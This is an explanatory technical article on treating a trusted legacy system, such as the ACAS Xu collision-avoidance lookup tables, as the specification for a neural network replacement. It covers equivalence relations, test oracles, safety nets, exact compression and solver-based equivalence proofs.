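# Using a trusted legacy system as the specification for the neural network that replaces it

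## What does it mean to use an old system as the specification for its replacement?

Engineers sometimes replace an older piece of software with a neural network that does the same job. The older system may be a table of stored answers, a set of hand-written rules, a simulator or the controller of a machine. People have used it for years, know how it works and trust it. Below, the *original* is this older system and the *replacement* is the network. The original can supply training examples, and engineers can also check the replacement against it. The original then serves as a *specification*, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for each input that is precise enough to check a system against.

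Most networks have no statement of what counts as a correct output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of animals. Nobody can write down when its output is correct, and anyone who could would probably not need a network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), work on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) has concentrated on local robustness, roughly the property that a small change to an input does not change the output. A network can be locally robust around a picture of a cat and still label that picture, and every slightly altered version of it, "dog". The relevant inputs usually lack a definition too. No formula identifies which arrays of pixels are photographs of animals, so specifications commonly use small regions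 around each training example instead, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second, highly specialised network in place of a property that nobody can write down. A machine can check one network against the other, but the second network is also learned and has no history of service. An old rule base or controller has that history, and it produces an output when given an input, so nobody needs to define a correct output in general.

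### How a network copies a system

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU unit with weight −1 and bias 18.4 outputs 1.4 for an input of 17, and 0 for an input of 20. A network used to choose among options outputs one score per option, and the surrounding program takes the option with the highest score, an operation called *argmax*.

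During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce a *loss*, the measure engineers have chosen of how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of examples. The desired outputs can come from another system. Researchers then call that system the *teacher*, the network the *student*, and the procedure *distillation*. The teacher is usually a larger network, but it can also be an ordinary program, which engineers can run to generate as many examples as time allows.

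A low loss shows only that a network is close to the old system on average. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2021) defines the ideal copy of a program as one that gives the same output on every input. But the condition it sets for one of its networks is an average deviation of at most 10 per cent over a collection of code snippets. A network could meet that condition and still make very large errors on a few snippets, which a specification over all inputs would forbid.

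### What "matches the original" can mean

A heater comes on when the room is below 18 degrees, and its power increases as the room gets colder. For a temperature *T* in the allowed range of 10 to 25 degrees, the original system computes *f(T)* = max(0, 18 − *T*), and the heater is on whenever the result is positive. A network trained on examples of this rule has learned a threshold of 18.4 instead, so it computes *g(T)* = max(0, 18.4 − *T*), which is the single ReLU unit described above.

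The strictest relation demands *f(x)* = *g(x)* for every allowed input *x*. The heater network fails it, since at 17 degrees the original outputs 1 and the network 1.4. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, observe that strict equality is often too strong a requirement, and define looser relations. One asks that the distance between the outputs stay below a tolerance ε on every input:

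‖*f(x)* − *g(x)*‖ < ε for all *x*.

The bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, such as the largest difference in any single output. The heater network's worst-case error is 0.4, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.5. Another relation, argmax equivalence, holds whenever both systems always pick the same top option. Two classifiers with the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) agree in this sense, because both choose the second option. The heater network is not argmax equivalent to its original, because at 18.2 degrees the original leaves the heater off and the network turns it on.

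*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends the tolerance for tasks with numerical outputs and the top choice for classification, and calls the top-choice relation the more relaxed of the two. This fits how people use them, but neither relation implies the other. A network that outputs exactly twice the original's number makes the right decision at every temperature but is wrong by 8 at 10 degrees.

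Other conditions are one-sided, meaning they permit disagreement in one direction only. If the danger is frozen pipes, it is sensible to require that the replacement turn the heater on whenever the original would. A threshold of 18.4 meets this condition and a threshold of 17.6 does not, although both are equally close to the original 18. If the danger is overheating, 17.6 is acceptable and 18.4 is not. The old rule doesn't specify which mistake is worse, so someone has to decide that before "never less cautious than the original" has any meaning.

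| Condition, for every temperature from 10 to 25 degrees | Threshold 18.4 | Threshold 17.6 | Twice the original's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | no | no | no |
| Output within 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Same on/off decision | no | no | yes |
| On wherever the original is on | yes | no | yes |
| Off wherever the original is off | no | yes | yes |

Engineers often report *agreement* rather than a verdict. Agreement is the percentage of inputs on which the two systems make the same decision, and it means little unless the inputs are specified. The 18.4 network disagrees with its original only from 18 up to 18.4 degrees. If all temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees are equally likely, agreement is about 97.3 per cent. If all the test readings are below 17 degrees, it is 100 per cent. But a working heater keeps a room near its threshold, and in a room that stays between 17.5 and 18.5 degrees,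 agreement can fall to 60 per cent.

Tolerances have another weakness when a system is replaced more than once. Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out that approximate relations need not be transitive. Suppose a second network copies the first and learns a threshold of 18.8. Each network's threshold is within 0.5 of the one it copied, but the second network's is 0.8 away from the original rule's.

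A complete specification therefore has the form "for every input *x* in the set *X*, the old system's output *f(x)* and the network's output *g(x)* stand in the relation *R*". The old system supplies only *f*, so people still have to choose *X* and *R*.

### Test oracles and pseudo-oracles

Software testers have used programs in this way for decades. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978 and distinguishes practical oracles from the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. A practical oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. By these definitions, an old system whose outputs the new one must reproduce is unsound wherever those outputs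 are wrong, and incomplete wherever a different output would also be right.

Some programs have no obvious oracle because people wrote them, in Weyuker's words, "in order to determine the answer in the first place". For these, Davis and Weyuker introduced the *pseudo-oracle*, a second program that a different team writes independently for the same task, perhaps in a different programming language. A test passes when the two outputs match. Regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything, assumes that the previous version of the program can serve as the oracle for existing functions. In *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), McKeeman fed automatically generated programs to several compilers and looked for differences in the results. He gave replacing old software with a new implementation as a case where identical behaviour is important. *Perception and Practices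 of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how engineers at Google use the technique, running two versions of a system on the same input.

Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager, in *Refactoring of Legacy Software using Model Learning and Equivalence Checking*, report a case at Philips that is close to replacing a system with a neural network. The company had rewritten a component that starts up and shuts down a radiology system, and had no formal specification of the old version. The team sent sequences of inputs to both versions, built a model of each from the responses, and ran a tool that searched for a sequence on which the models differed. One such *counterexample* exposed a fault in the new version that the existing tests had missed. Another, 23 steps long, led to a fault in the old version, which failed to reset a flag and so ignored the off button. The tool found the differences,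 and people decided which version to repair. After repairs to both, the tool found the two models equivalent for all 12 kinds of input.

People still use this method when an AI system writes the new program. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 AI agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent ran into the same bug. Carlini then had GCC, a long-established compiler, translate a random majority of the kernel's files and had the new compiler translate the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had mistranslated at least one of its share of the files. This test did not require the new compiler to match GCC. The code it produced could differ from GCC's, and was in fact slower, as long as the combined kernel worked. Carlini warns that the check must be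 nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

When two independent programs agree, that is some evidence that both are right, assuming they would seldom make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *Differential Monitoring*, by Muehlboeck and Henzinger, summarises their finding that the faults of programs that different people wrote to the same specification were not completely independent. A network trained on the original is not independent of it at all, because the original's faults were among its training examples, so the precedent of treating agreement as evidence of correctness does not carry over. Agreement between the two shows that the copying worked, but any reason to think their shared output is right has to come from what people know about the original.

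### What an original must provide

An old system can serve as a specification only if it gives an output for every input the replacement will receive. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a *partial* function, which may give no verdict on some cases, and old systems often have such gaps. A rule base may have no rule for an unusual combination of readings. A lookup table has outputs only for the points on its grid, which is a problem for the aircraft table in the next section. The network still produces an output for inputs in these gaps, but the old system has none to compare it with.

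The old system should also give the same output each time for the same input. If its output depends on timing or random numbers, it is arbitrary to require the replacement to match one particular run. Muehlboeck and Henzinger, who run two programs side by side and use each as the specification of the other, regard the risk that one program may overconstrain the other as their main challenge. McKeeman found a similar problem with deterministic compilers. The C standard leaves some constructs open, so two correct compilers can differ. In both cases, the remedy is to specify which differences are acceptable, which requires some of the specification writing that using the old system was supposed to avoid.

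The original also has to remain in working order after its retirement, because stored outputs cover only the inputs that somebody recorded, and retraining or a new operating condition will raise others. It has to be fast enough to query, too. At Philips, the team had to wait ten seconds after each input, and the first model of the old component took nine hours to build, even with only nine kinds of input.

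Finally, there must be a reason to trust the old system, and age alone is a poor one. The European Union's regulation on railway risk assessment (2013) lets a company justify a new system by comparing it with a "reference system". The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. A controller with a spotless record in one setting therefore cannot serve as a reference for a different setting. Where the new system deviates from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe. This condition is one-sided, but it applies to safety rather than outputs, and comparing outputs cannot establish that it is met.

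### Replacing for economy and replacing for improvement

Whether a deviation is a fault depends on why people wanted the replacement. Renda and colleagues show this with a single simulator, a program of about 10,000 lines that predicts how many clock cycles a processor needs to run a snippet of code. They first trained a network to copy the simulator and run faster. The copy handled 2,820 snippets per second against the simulator's 1,742, and its predictions deviated from the simulator's by 9.1 per cent on average. Measured against a real processor, the copy's error was 27.1 per cent and the simulator's was 25.0 per cent. Here every deviation is a fault that the user accepts in return for speed, and the ideal is zero.

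They then trained the copy further on timings from the real processor, and its error fell to as little as half of the simulator's. The simulator is a starting point for this network, and matching it closely is no longer a merit. Suppose a snippet really takes 100 cycles and the simulator predicts 125. A perfect prediction would differ from the simulator's by 20 per cent and fail the 10 per cent limit that the fast copy had to meet. Anyone who wants to use a weaker, trusted AI model to check a stronger one faces the same difficulty, because the stronger model is used for its better performance.

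As a compromise, Renda and colleagues also used a network to search for better simulator settings, then put those settings into the simulator and discarded the network. This reduced the error from 25.0 to 23.7 per cent, a much smaller improvement than retraining achieved, but users kept a hand-written program they could reason about.

Barr and colleagues make a similar distinction for ordinary software. When a modification only corrects a fault, the desired behaviour stays the same and the old oracle remains valid. When the requirements change, the new oracle must override the old one on some inputs and agree with it on the rest. A replacement meant to improve on the original needs this second kind of oracle, and whoever builds it must know for which inputs the original should no longer be the standard.

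## Can a neural network be checked against a lookup table entry by entry?

A lookup table is the easiest kind of old system to check a network against. It stores one output for each point on a grid of inputs, so engineers can run the network on every grid point and compare the outputs. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family, the planned successor to the system airliners carry today. The ACAS Xu table is too large for most aircraft computers, and researchers have been trying to replace it with neural networks for about ten years.

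### How the table works

About once a second, ACAS Xu issues an *advisory*, which is one of five instructions. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone can carry on. The other four are weak left and weak right, which are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right, which are turns of 3 degrees per second. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven inputs that determine the choice:

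- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the direction in which the intruder is heading
- the drone's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory, which helps to keep the instructions consistent

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. In such a model, each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and each step earns a reward or a penalty. A method called dynamic programming then computes a score for every advisory in every state. In its standard form, the score of advisory *a* in state *s* is

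*Q(s, a)* = *r(s, a)* + Σ *P(s′ | s, a)* · max *Q(s′, a′)*,

where *r* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability that the encounter moves to state *s′*, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is over the advisories *a′* available there. A computer applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. In flight, the system only has to look up the five scores for the current state and issue the advisory with the highest one. (Some papers store costs instead of scores, and then the lowest wins.)

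The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly, and Julian and colleagues treat this reduced table as the original. It has 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up over 2 GB. Modern computers can hold that easily, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the aim was to fit the system onto older hardware. Julian and colleagues estimate that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

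### Training a network to keep the table's decisions

The network built by Julian and colleagues has about 600,000 parameters and takes up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. It receives the seven inputs and outputs five scores. When they trained it in the obvious way, by minimising the squared difference between its scores and the table's, it reproduced only 72–74 per cent of the table's turn advisories.

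Small errors in a network's scores can change which advisory it chooses, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores. Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10.0 and clear of conflict at 9.8. One network outputs 9.7 and 9.9, and another outputs 10.3 and 9.7. Both are wrong by 0.3 on the first score and 0.1 on the second, so their squared errors are identical, but only the first network chooses clear of conflict instead of the left turn.

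Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times as large as for the others, because every state has four other advisories. With this change, the network kept 90–94 per cent of the turn advisories and disagreed with the table at 2.02 per cent of all 120 million grid points. The errors were thus concentrated in the states where the drone has to turn, and fewer than 2.02 per cent of the clear-of-conflict advisories must have changed.

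Before choosing an advisory, ACAS Xu adjusts the scores. For example, it lowers the score for clear of conflict after a strong turn so that the alert does not end too early. The asymmetric loss widens the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so these small adjustments changed the network's choice less often than the table's, although the network had copied the table's stored decisions. Julian and colleagues fixed this by using the best advisory after adjustment in the loss.

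The researchers also updated the table's scores partway through the project because the first version too often declared an encounter clear and then issued another alert. The single large network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together, the small networks ran slightly faster than the table.

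### Do the public networks match today's tables?

A set of 45 ACAS Xu networks has been public since 2017. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (April 2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of them with lookup tables state by state. The networks matched the tables on 92.3–98.5 per cent of the clear-of-conflict states, but on only 57.4–70.0 per cent of the states that call for a turn. An overall average can hide this gap. The first network matched on 97.76 per cent of clear-of-conflict states and 57.44 per cent of turn states, so if nine states in ten were clear of conflict, its overall agreement would be 93.7 per cent.

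These figures are far worse than the 90–94 per cent from 2018. Boniol and colleagues say the gap between the two kinds of state arises because the networks struggle where the boundaries between advisories are narrow and complex. That explanation assumes the networks were trained on the tables used in the test, but there is good evidence that they were not.

Boniol and colleagues' tables follow ED-275, a European standard from December 2020. The public networks are older. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used them to demonstrate a verification method and described them as an early prototype. Boniol and colleagues credit the networks they tested to Julian and colleagues' 2018 study, but describe them as having six hidden layers of 50 units. That fits the 2017 set, whereas the small networks in the 2018 study had 45 units per layer.

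The grids differ too. The 2017 networks cover nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, while the standard's tables cover ten. The 2018 table had 120 million points in all. The newer tables have about 449 million, with 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 points (about 89.8 million) for each of the five previous advisories. People outside the project can't easily compare the old and new tables directly. Jia and Rinard (2021) report in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that the owners of the data behind the public networks told them regulations prevented its release.

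So the 57–70 per cent almost certainly reflects both the networks' errors in copying their own table and the changes between that table and the current one. Measuring the loss from compression alone would require training new networks on the ED-275 tables and repeating the comparison. The figure still matters to anyone considering replacing the current tables with the public networks, because the five that Boniol and colleagues tested give a different advisory in about 30 to 43 per cent of the states that need a turn, whatever the cause. A specification that requires a network to match the table has to identify the table's version.

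Katz and colleagues found an input on which a network contradicted even its own table. They were checking the rule that, when the height separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the next should be weak left or clear of conflict. The network broke this rule on that input, and they planned to retrain it.

### Safety nets

If engineers know which inputs a network gets wrong, they don't have to make it perfect. They can store the right answers for those inputs in a small table, called a *safety net*, and consult it before the network. Researchers have built safety nets in two ways, which give different guarantees.

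Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use the more direct way, in a study from August 2026:

1. They train the networks on the whole table. They hold back no test data, because the networks only have to memorise a known list and will never face a grid point outside it.
2. They run the networks on every grid point and compare each output with the table's advisory.
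3. Wherever the two differ, they store the grid point and the correct advisory in the safety net.
4. In use, the program rounds the current input to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the safety net. If it is there, the program issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

The combined system agrees with the table on every grid point, however bad the network is. This guarantee comes entirely from comparing the network with the table and storing corrections in the safety net. A better network only makes the safety net smaller, and a network that was wrong everywhere would need one as large as the table.

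Christensen and colleagues did not have the ACAS Xu tables, so they used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which gives turn advisories, and VCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend. The HCAS networks were right on 99.65 per cent of grid points, and with the safety net the system takes up 4.76 MiB. The VCAS networks were right on 97.77 per cent, and that system takes up 222.83 MiB.

VCAS has nine networks, each with 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 grid points, for a total of 36,481,185. The networks are wrong on 2.23 per cent of these points, or about 813,500. Christensen and colleagues report that each stored correction takes about 280 bytes, so the corrections should take roughly 217 MiB, close to the 221.40 MiB they measured. The networks account for only 1.44 MiB.

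Most of those 280 bytes are overhead from the search structure. Each entry records only four coordinates and an advisory, which Christensen and colleagues note would fit in 17 bytes. They estimate that the whole system would shrink to 20 MiB with entries at that size, although 813,500 entries of 17 bytes plus the networks come to less than 15 MiB.

The paper compares the sizes of its safety nets with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, and on that basis reports a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. But the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller than 4 GiB. The safety nets return only an advisory, so a fairer comparison is with a plain array that uses one byte for each grid point. The array doesn't need to store coordinates, because an entry's position identifies its grid point.

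| What the system stores | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, 4 bytes each | 41.0 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
| Safety net and networks, as built | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain array, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Safety net with compact entries (13 or 17 bytes) and networks | 3.3 MiB | 14.6 MiB |
| Safety net with 5-byte entries (grid position and advisory) and networks | 3.3 MiB | 5.3 MiB |

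As built, both systems are larger than the plain array of the decisions they reproduce. For HCAS, better packing can't change this, because the networks alone take up 3.22 MiB. For VCAS, a well-packed safety net saves space. The method works, but these two examples are weak evidence that it is efficient.

Christensen and colleagues warn against reading their sizes as estimates for a real aircraft. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the inputs. They calculate that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu at a similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If the networks were still wrong on 0.35 per cent of states, each would need over 4 million corrections. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used are much coarser than this projection, with about 9 million states for each combination of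 previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. At the same error rate, each network would need about 31,000 corrections, which is manageable. But small networks may well make more errors on the more complicated table.

### Proving agreement over boxes

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built the earlier kind of safety net, which covers the space between grid points as well. Neighbouring grid values divide the input space into boxes, with a grid point at each corner. For each box, a verification program works out every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it. The box passes if each of those advisories also appears at one of the corners:

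advisories of the network in the box ⊆ advisories of the table at the corners.

If the box fails, or if the programs cannot prove that it passes, the box goes into the safety net, and the system uses the table for any input inside that box.

Damour and colleagues checked only aircraft with no height separation, flying at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes. They first ran a fast program that can prove a box safe but otherwise gives no result. This took about 15 minutes. Slower, exact programs then took 48 to 63 hours to check the remaining boxes. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, but the proof does not cover other speeds.

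In 87 per cent of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so a network that passes must give exactly that advisory throughout. In the rest, the condition is looser. Suppose the table advises a strong left turn when the intruder is 1,000 feet away and clear of conflict at 1,500 feet. A table that rounds to the nearest entry switches between them at 1,250 feet. A network could switch at 1,010 feet and still pass, although the drone would then carry on at distances where the table advises a turn. This is a one-to-many specification, which accepts several outputs for the same input. It may well be reasonable, since the table switches at 1,250 feet only because of where the grid points lie. But it means the proof does not show that the network and the table always give the same advisory.

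### Which certification objectives the sweep meets

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that software meets its requirements. When a neural network replaces a lookup table, the table can serve as the requirement. ACAS Xu's tables are part of its published standard, so Damour and colleagues treat a network's agreement with them as compliance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning in 2024, with a numbered list of objectives. Christensen and colleagues argue that sweeping every grid point and storing the errors meets several of them, and they single out three:

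- **LM-04** asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical theory gives limits that are usually too loose to be useful. After the sweep, there are no new inputs, and the error of the combined system is zero on all of them.
- **LM-10** asks for a check of the trained model against its requirements. The sweep checks every grid point.
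- **IMP-11** asks for the same check on the model in the form that will run on the aircraft.

The argument for the first two is convincing as long as the system rounds its inputs. For IMP-11, it matters which computer runs the sweep, because different computers can round the numbers inside a network slightly differently. When two advisories have almost equal scores, that can change which one the network chooses. Jia and Rinard point out that a sweep avoids this problem if it runs on the target hardware or an accurate simulation of it. A sweep run only on a desktop computer could miss these changes.

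In June 2026 EASA proposed a new version of the guidance, which splits LM-04 into one objective for before training and one for after. Christensen and colleagues claim only that the sweep meets the second. No regulator has endorsed their argument, and meeting these objectives would not be enough to certify an aircraft system. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets out the longer argument that a combination of network and table would need, based on an industry standard that was still in preparation. Damour and colleagues also planned to compare the two designs in simulated encounters. That seems wise, because *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports collisions in simulated flight with the early networks, even under favourable assumptions.

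### Inputs between grid points

Real sensor readings almost never fall exactly on a grid point, and checking the network at every grid point doesn't test its answers in between. The simplest solution is to keep inputs between grid points from reaching the network. Jia and Rinard do this by rounding each input to the nearest grid value before the network runs. If *q(x)* is the rounded version of input *x*, the system computes *g(q(x))* instead of *g(x)*. There are only finitely many rounded inputs, so a computer can check the network by running it on all of them.

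Checking every table entry is much faster than analysing the network's internal calculations. Jia and Rinard trained two networks on tables from a modified version of HCAS with 860,672 grid points. The smaller network agreed with the table on 96.87 per cent of the points and the larger on 98.54 per cent. Running the larger network on the whole grid took 0.87 seconds, and that one run could have checked any number of safety properties. A verification program took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network. Rounding inputs to grid points slowed the network down by about 2 per cent.

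Rounding does harm if it discards useful detail. In HCAS, the grid values for distance are 25 feet apart when the intruder is very close but 8,000 feet apart at the far end, so the system treats an intruder at 51,000 feet as if it were at 48,000. Whether this makes the replacement worse than the original depends on what the original does between grid points, which the sources disagree about. Christensen and colleagues describe rounding as a deliberate departure from the original tables, which they say blend the scores of neighbouring grid points (interpolation). They cite Julian and colleagues for this.

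Rounding to the nearest grid point and blending the scores of neighbouring points can give different advisories. Suppose the scores at grid point A are 10 for clear of conflict and 0 for a left turn, and at the neighbouring point B they are 0 and 6. A system that rounds switches to the left turn halfway from A to B. The blended scores there are 5 and 3, so a system that blends still advises clear of conflict and doesn't switch until 62.5 per cent of the way.

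In their own paper, Julian and colleagues write that the 2018 table uses "nearest-neighbor interpolation" when a reading falls between grid points. This means rounding the reading to the closest grid point and using that point's scores, without blending in any others. Boniol and colleagues describe the current tables in the same way. Christensen and colleagues are therefore mistaken about the 2018 table, perhaps because of the word "interpolation".

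If the original system also rounds each input *x* to a grid point *q(x)*, it computes *f(q(x))*, while the network computes *g(q(x))*. Once a sweep and a safety net have made *f* and *g* equal at every grid point, these outputs are equal for every possible *x*, including those between grid points. Checking the entries one by one then proves that a single lookup gives the same advisory in both systems, provided that both use the same grid and rounding rule.

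### Storing the decisions exactly

Reproducing the table's decisions does not require a neural network. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables with *binary decision diagrams*, which reproduce every decision exactly. A binary decision diagram is like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one binary digit of the input, that lead to an output. When two parts of the chart are identical, the diagram stores only one and points to it from both places. Much of the diagram can be merged in ACAS Xu because large neighbouring regions share the same advisory.

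Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each input and write the numbers in binary, which takes 30 digits in all. They use a code in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit, so neighbouring states have similar codes and more parts of the diagram match. For each advisory, they build a diagram that returns "yes" on exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. Every state has exactly one advisory, so they can leave out the largest of the five diagrams and use its advisory as the default when the other four return "no". Changing the order of the questions can also shrink a diagram, and for one table it reduced the number of nodes from 902,180 to 483,638.

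The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, including the program code, compared with 944 MB for the original table. A plain array of the same decisions would need about 90 MB, so the diagrams, unlike the HCAS and VCAS safety nets, are far smaller than the obvious alternative. Boniol and colleagues then ran the finished program on every entry of the tables and found no differences. The program was also faster than the networks. On a desktop computer, it took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks. On four small embedded computers, it took 3 to 7 microseconds, compared with 72 to 514.

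The networks for one table are even smaller, at about 0.5 MB, but they make mistakes. Boniol and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that adding a safety net would bring the total to at least 65 MB, even with one input fixed. An exact diagram also makes it easy to check the table itself for bad advice. Some tables violate safety properties that researchers had proved for the networks.

### When is a network still worth having?

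The diagrams store only the best-scoring advisory, not the scores themselves. ACAS Xu needs the scores when several intruders are nearby, because it combines those for each intruder before choosing an advisory. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams therefore work only with a single intruder.

Even with one intruder, the scores matter. Because sensors are imprecise, the system described by Julian and colleagues uses several possible current states instead of a single estimate. It gives each state a weight, looks up the scores for all of them and issues the advisory with the highest weighted total. Suppose that it gives equal weight to grid points A and B from the earlier example. The table's scores average 5 for clear of conflict and 3 for the left turn, so the advisory is clear of conflict. Now suppose that a network matches every score except the one for clear of conflict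 at A, where it outputs 4 instead of 10. It still picks the same advisory as the table at A and at B, but its scores average 2 for clear of conflict and 3 for the left turn, so the advisory becomes a left turn.

A network can agree with the table on every entry and still give different advisories in flight. This is also true of the safety nets of Christensen and colleagues, whose networks learn only which advisory is best. The safety nets' guarantee holds for a system that looks up one state at a time.

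A network that outputs scores can be used in these calculations, and an entry-by-entry check is still useful if it compares the scores as well as the decisions. Suppose a sweep shows that every score at every grid point is within ε of the table's. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, every weighted total is also within ε of the table's. The network then gives the same advisory as the table whenever the table's best total leads the second best by more than 2ε. If the system adds up the scores for *n* intruders, the possible error grows to *n*ε.

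Julian and colleagues report a typical error of 0.923 for their network, but this cannot be used as ε because it is an average and some errors are much larger. A safety net could store the correct scores wherever the error exceeds a chosen limit, but it would probably have to be larger than one that corrects only decisions. When Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce scores instead of the best advisory, the share of grid points that needed correcting rose at least tenfold.

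The remaining reason to use a network is that it doesn't have to round its inputs to the table's grid points. Julian and colleagues found that their network's output varied smoothly between grid points, where the table's output jumps. They believe this is why the network avoided a near-collision in some simulated encounters where the table did not. To get this benefit, a designer has to give the network unrounded inputs. The designer can then check the network against the table only at the grid points, because between them the network is supposed to differ from the table.

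## How can agreement be proved over continuous inputs or between two networks?

A sweep can check a network at every grid point of a table, but a network that receives unrounded sensor readings has infinitely many possible inputs. Showing that it agrees with its original on all of them takes a proof that covers a whole region of inputs at once. In *equivalence checking*, a program either proves that two systems agree on every input in the region or finds a counterexample. The same methods apply when the original is itself a neural network, such as a large one that engineers have validated and then shrunk to fit a small chip. Most of the research concerns that case.

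Let *X* be the region, *f* the original and *g* the replacement. For every *x* in *X*, the program has to prove either the tolerance condition, |*fᵢ(x)* − *gᵢ(x)*| ≤ ε for each output *i*, or argmax equivalence, argmax *f(x)* = argmax *g(x)*.

The smallest ε for which the tolerance condition holds is the worst-case error on *X*.

### Searching for a counterexample

To prove such a statement, a program usually searches for a violation. It passes the negation, "there is an *x* in *X* with |*f(x)* − *g(x)*| > ε", to a *solver*, a program that determines whether any values satisfy all the constraints in a list. If the solver finds such values, *x* is a counterexample, and engineers can run both systems on it to confirm the difference. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the constraints are *unsatisfiable*, and the two systems agree within ε on all of *X*.

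For the heater from the first section, with a tolerance of 0.5, the constraints are

10 ≤ *T* ≤ 25, *f* = max(0, 18 − *T*), *g* = max(0, 18.4 − *T*), |*f* − *g*| > 0.5.

The solver splits each maximum into two cases. Below 18 degrees, both outputs are positive and *g* is larger by exactly 0.4. From 18 up to 18.4 degrees, only *g* is positive, and it is at most 0.4. At 18.4 degrees and above, both are 0. The remaining combination, with *f* positive and *g* zero, is impossible because the temperature would have to be both below 18 and at least 18.4. No case allows a gap above 0.5, so the constraints are unsatisfiable. With a tolerance of 0.3, the solver would return a counterexample such as 17 degrees.

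Both systems must receive the same input. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, join two networks into one that feeds a single input to both halves. If one half has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values on unchanged. A final layer subtracts one half's outputs from the other's, giving exactly *f(x)* − *g(x)* for networks *f* and *g*. Any tool that can bound a single network's output can then bound this difference.

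Such a bound also lets engineers transfer a proof from one system to the other. Xiang and Shao compressed ACAS Xu networks and used the smaller versions to verify the larger ones faster. For a choice between options, *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same 2τ margin as a sweep of a table's scores, since errors of up to τ in each score change one option's lead over another by at most 2τ. Suppose engineers have proved that the original scores a left turn at least 0.5 better than any other option throughout a region. If each of the replacement's scores is within 0.1 of the original's, the left turn still leads by at least 0.3 there.

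### Writing the original as constraints

A solver cannot treat the old system as a sealed box. It needs a formula for each part:

- **ReLU unit** with input *z* and output *y*: either *z* ≤ 0 and *y* = 0, or *z* ≥ 0 and *y* = *z*. The weighted sums between units are ordinary linear equations.
- **Decision tree:** one constraint for each path from the root to a leaf, such as "if the distance is below 1,000 feet and the intruder is closing, the output is a left turn".
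- **Rule base:** one constraint for each rule. Where rules overlap, the constraints must also settle which rule wins, for instance by adding "and rule 1 does not apply" to the condition of rule 2.
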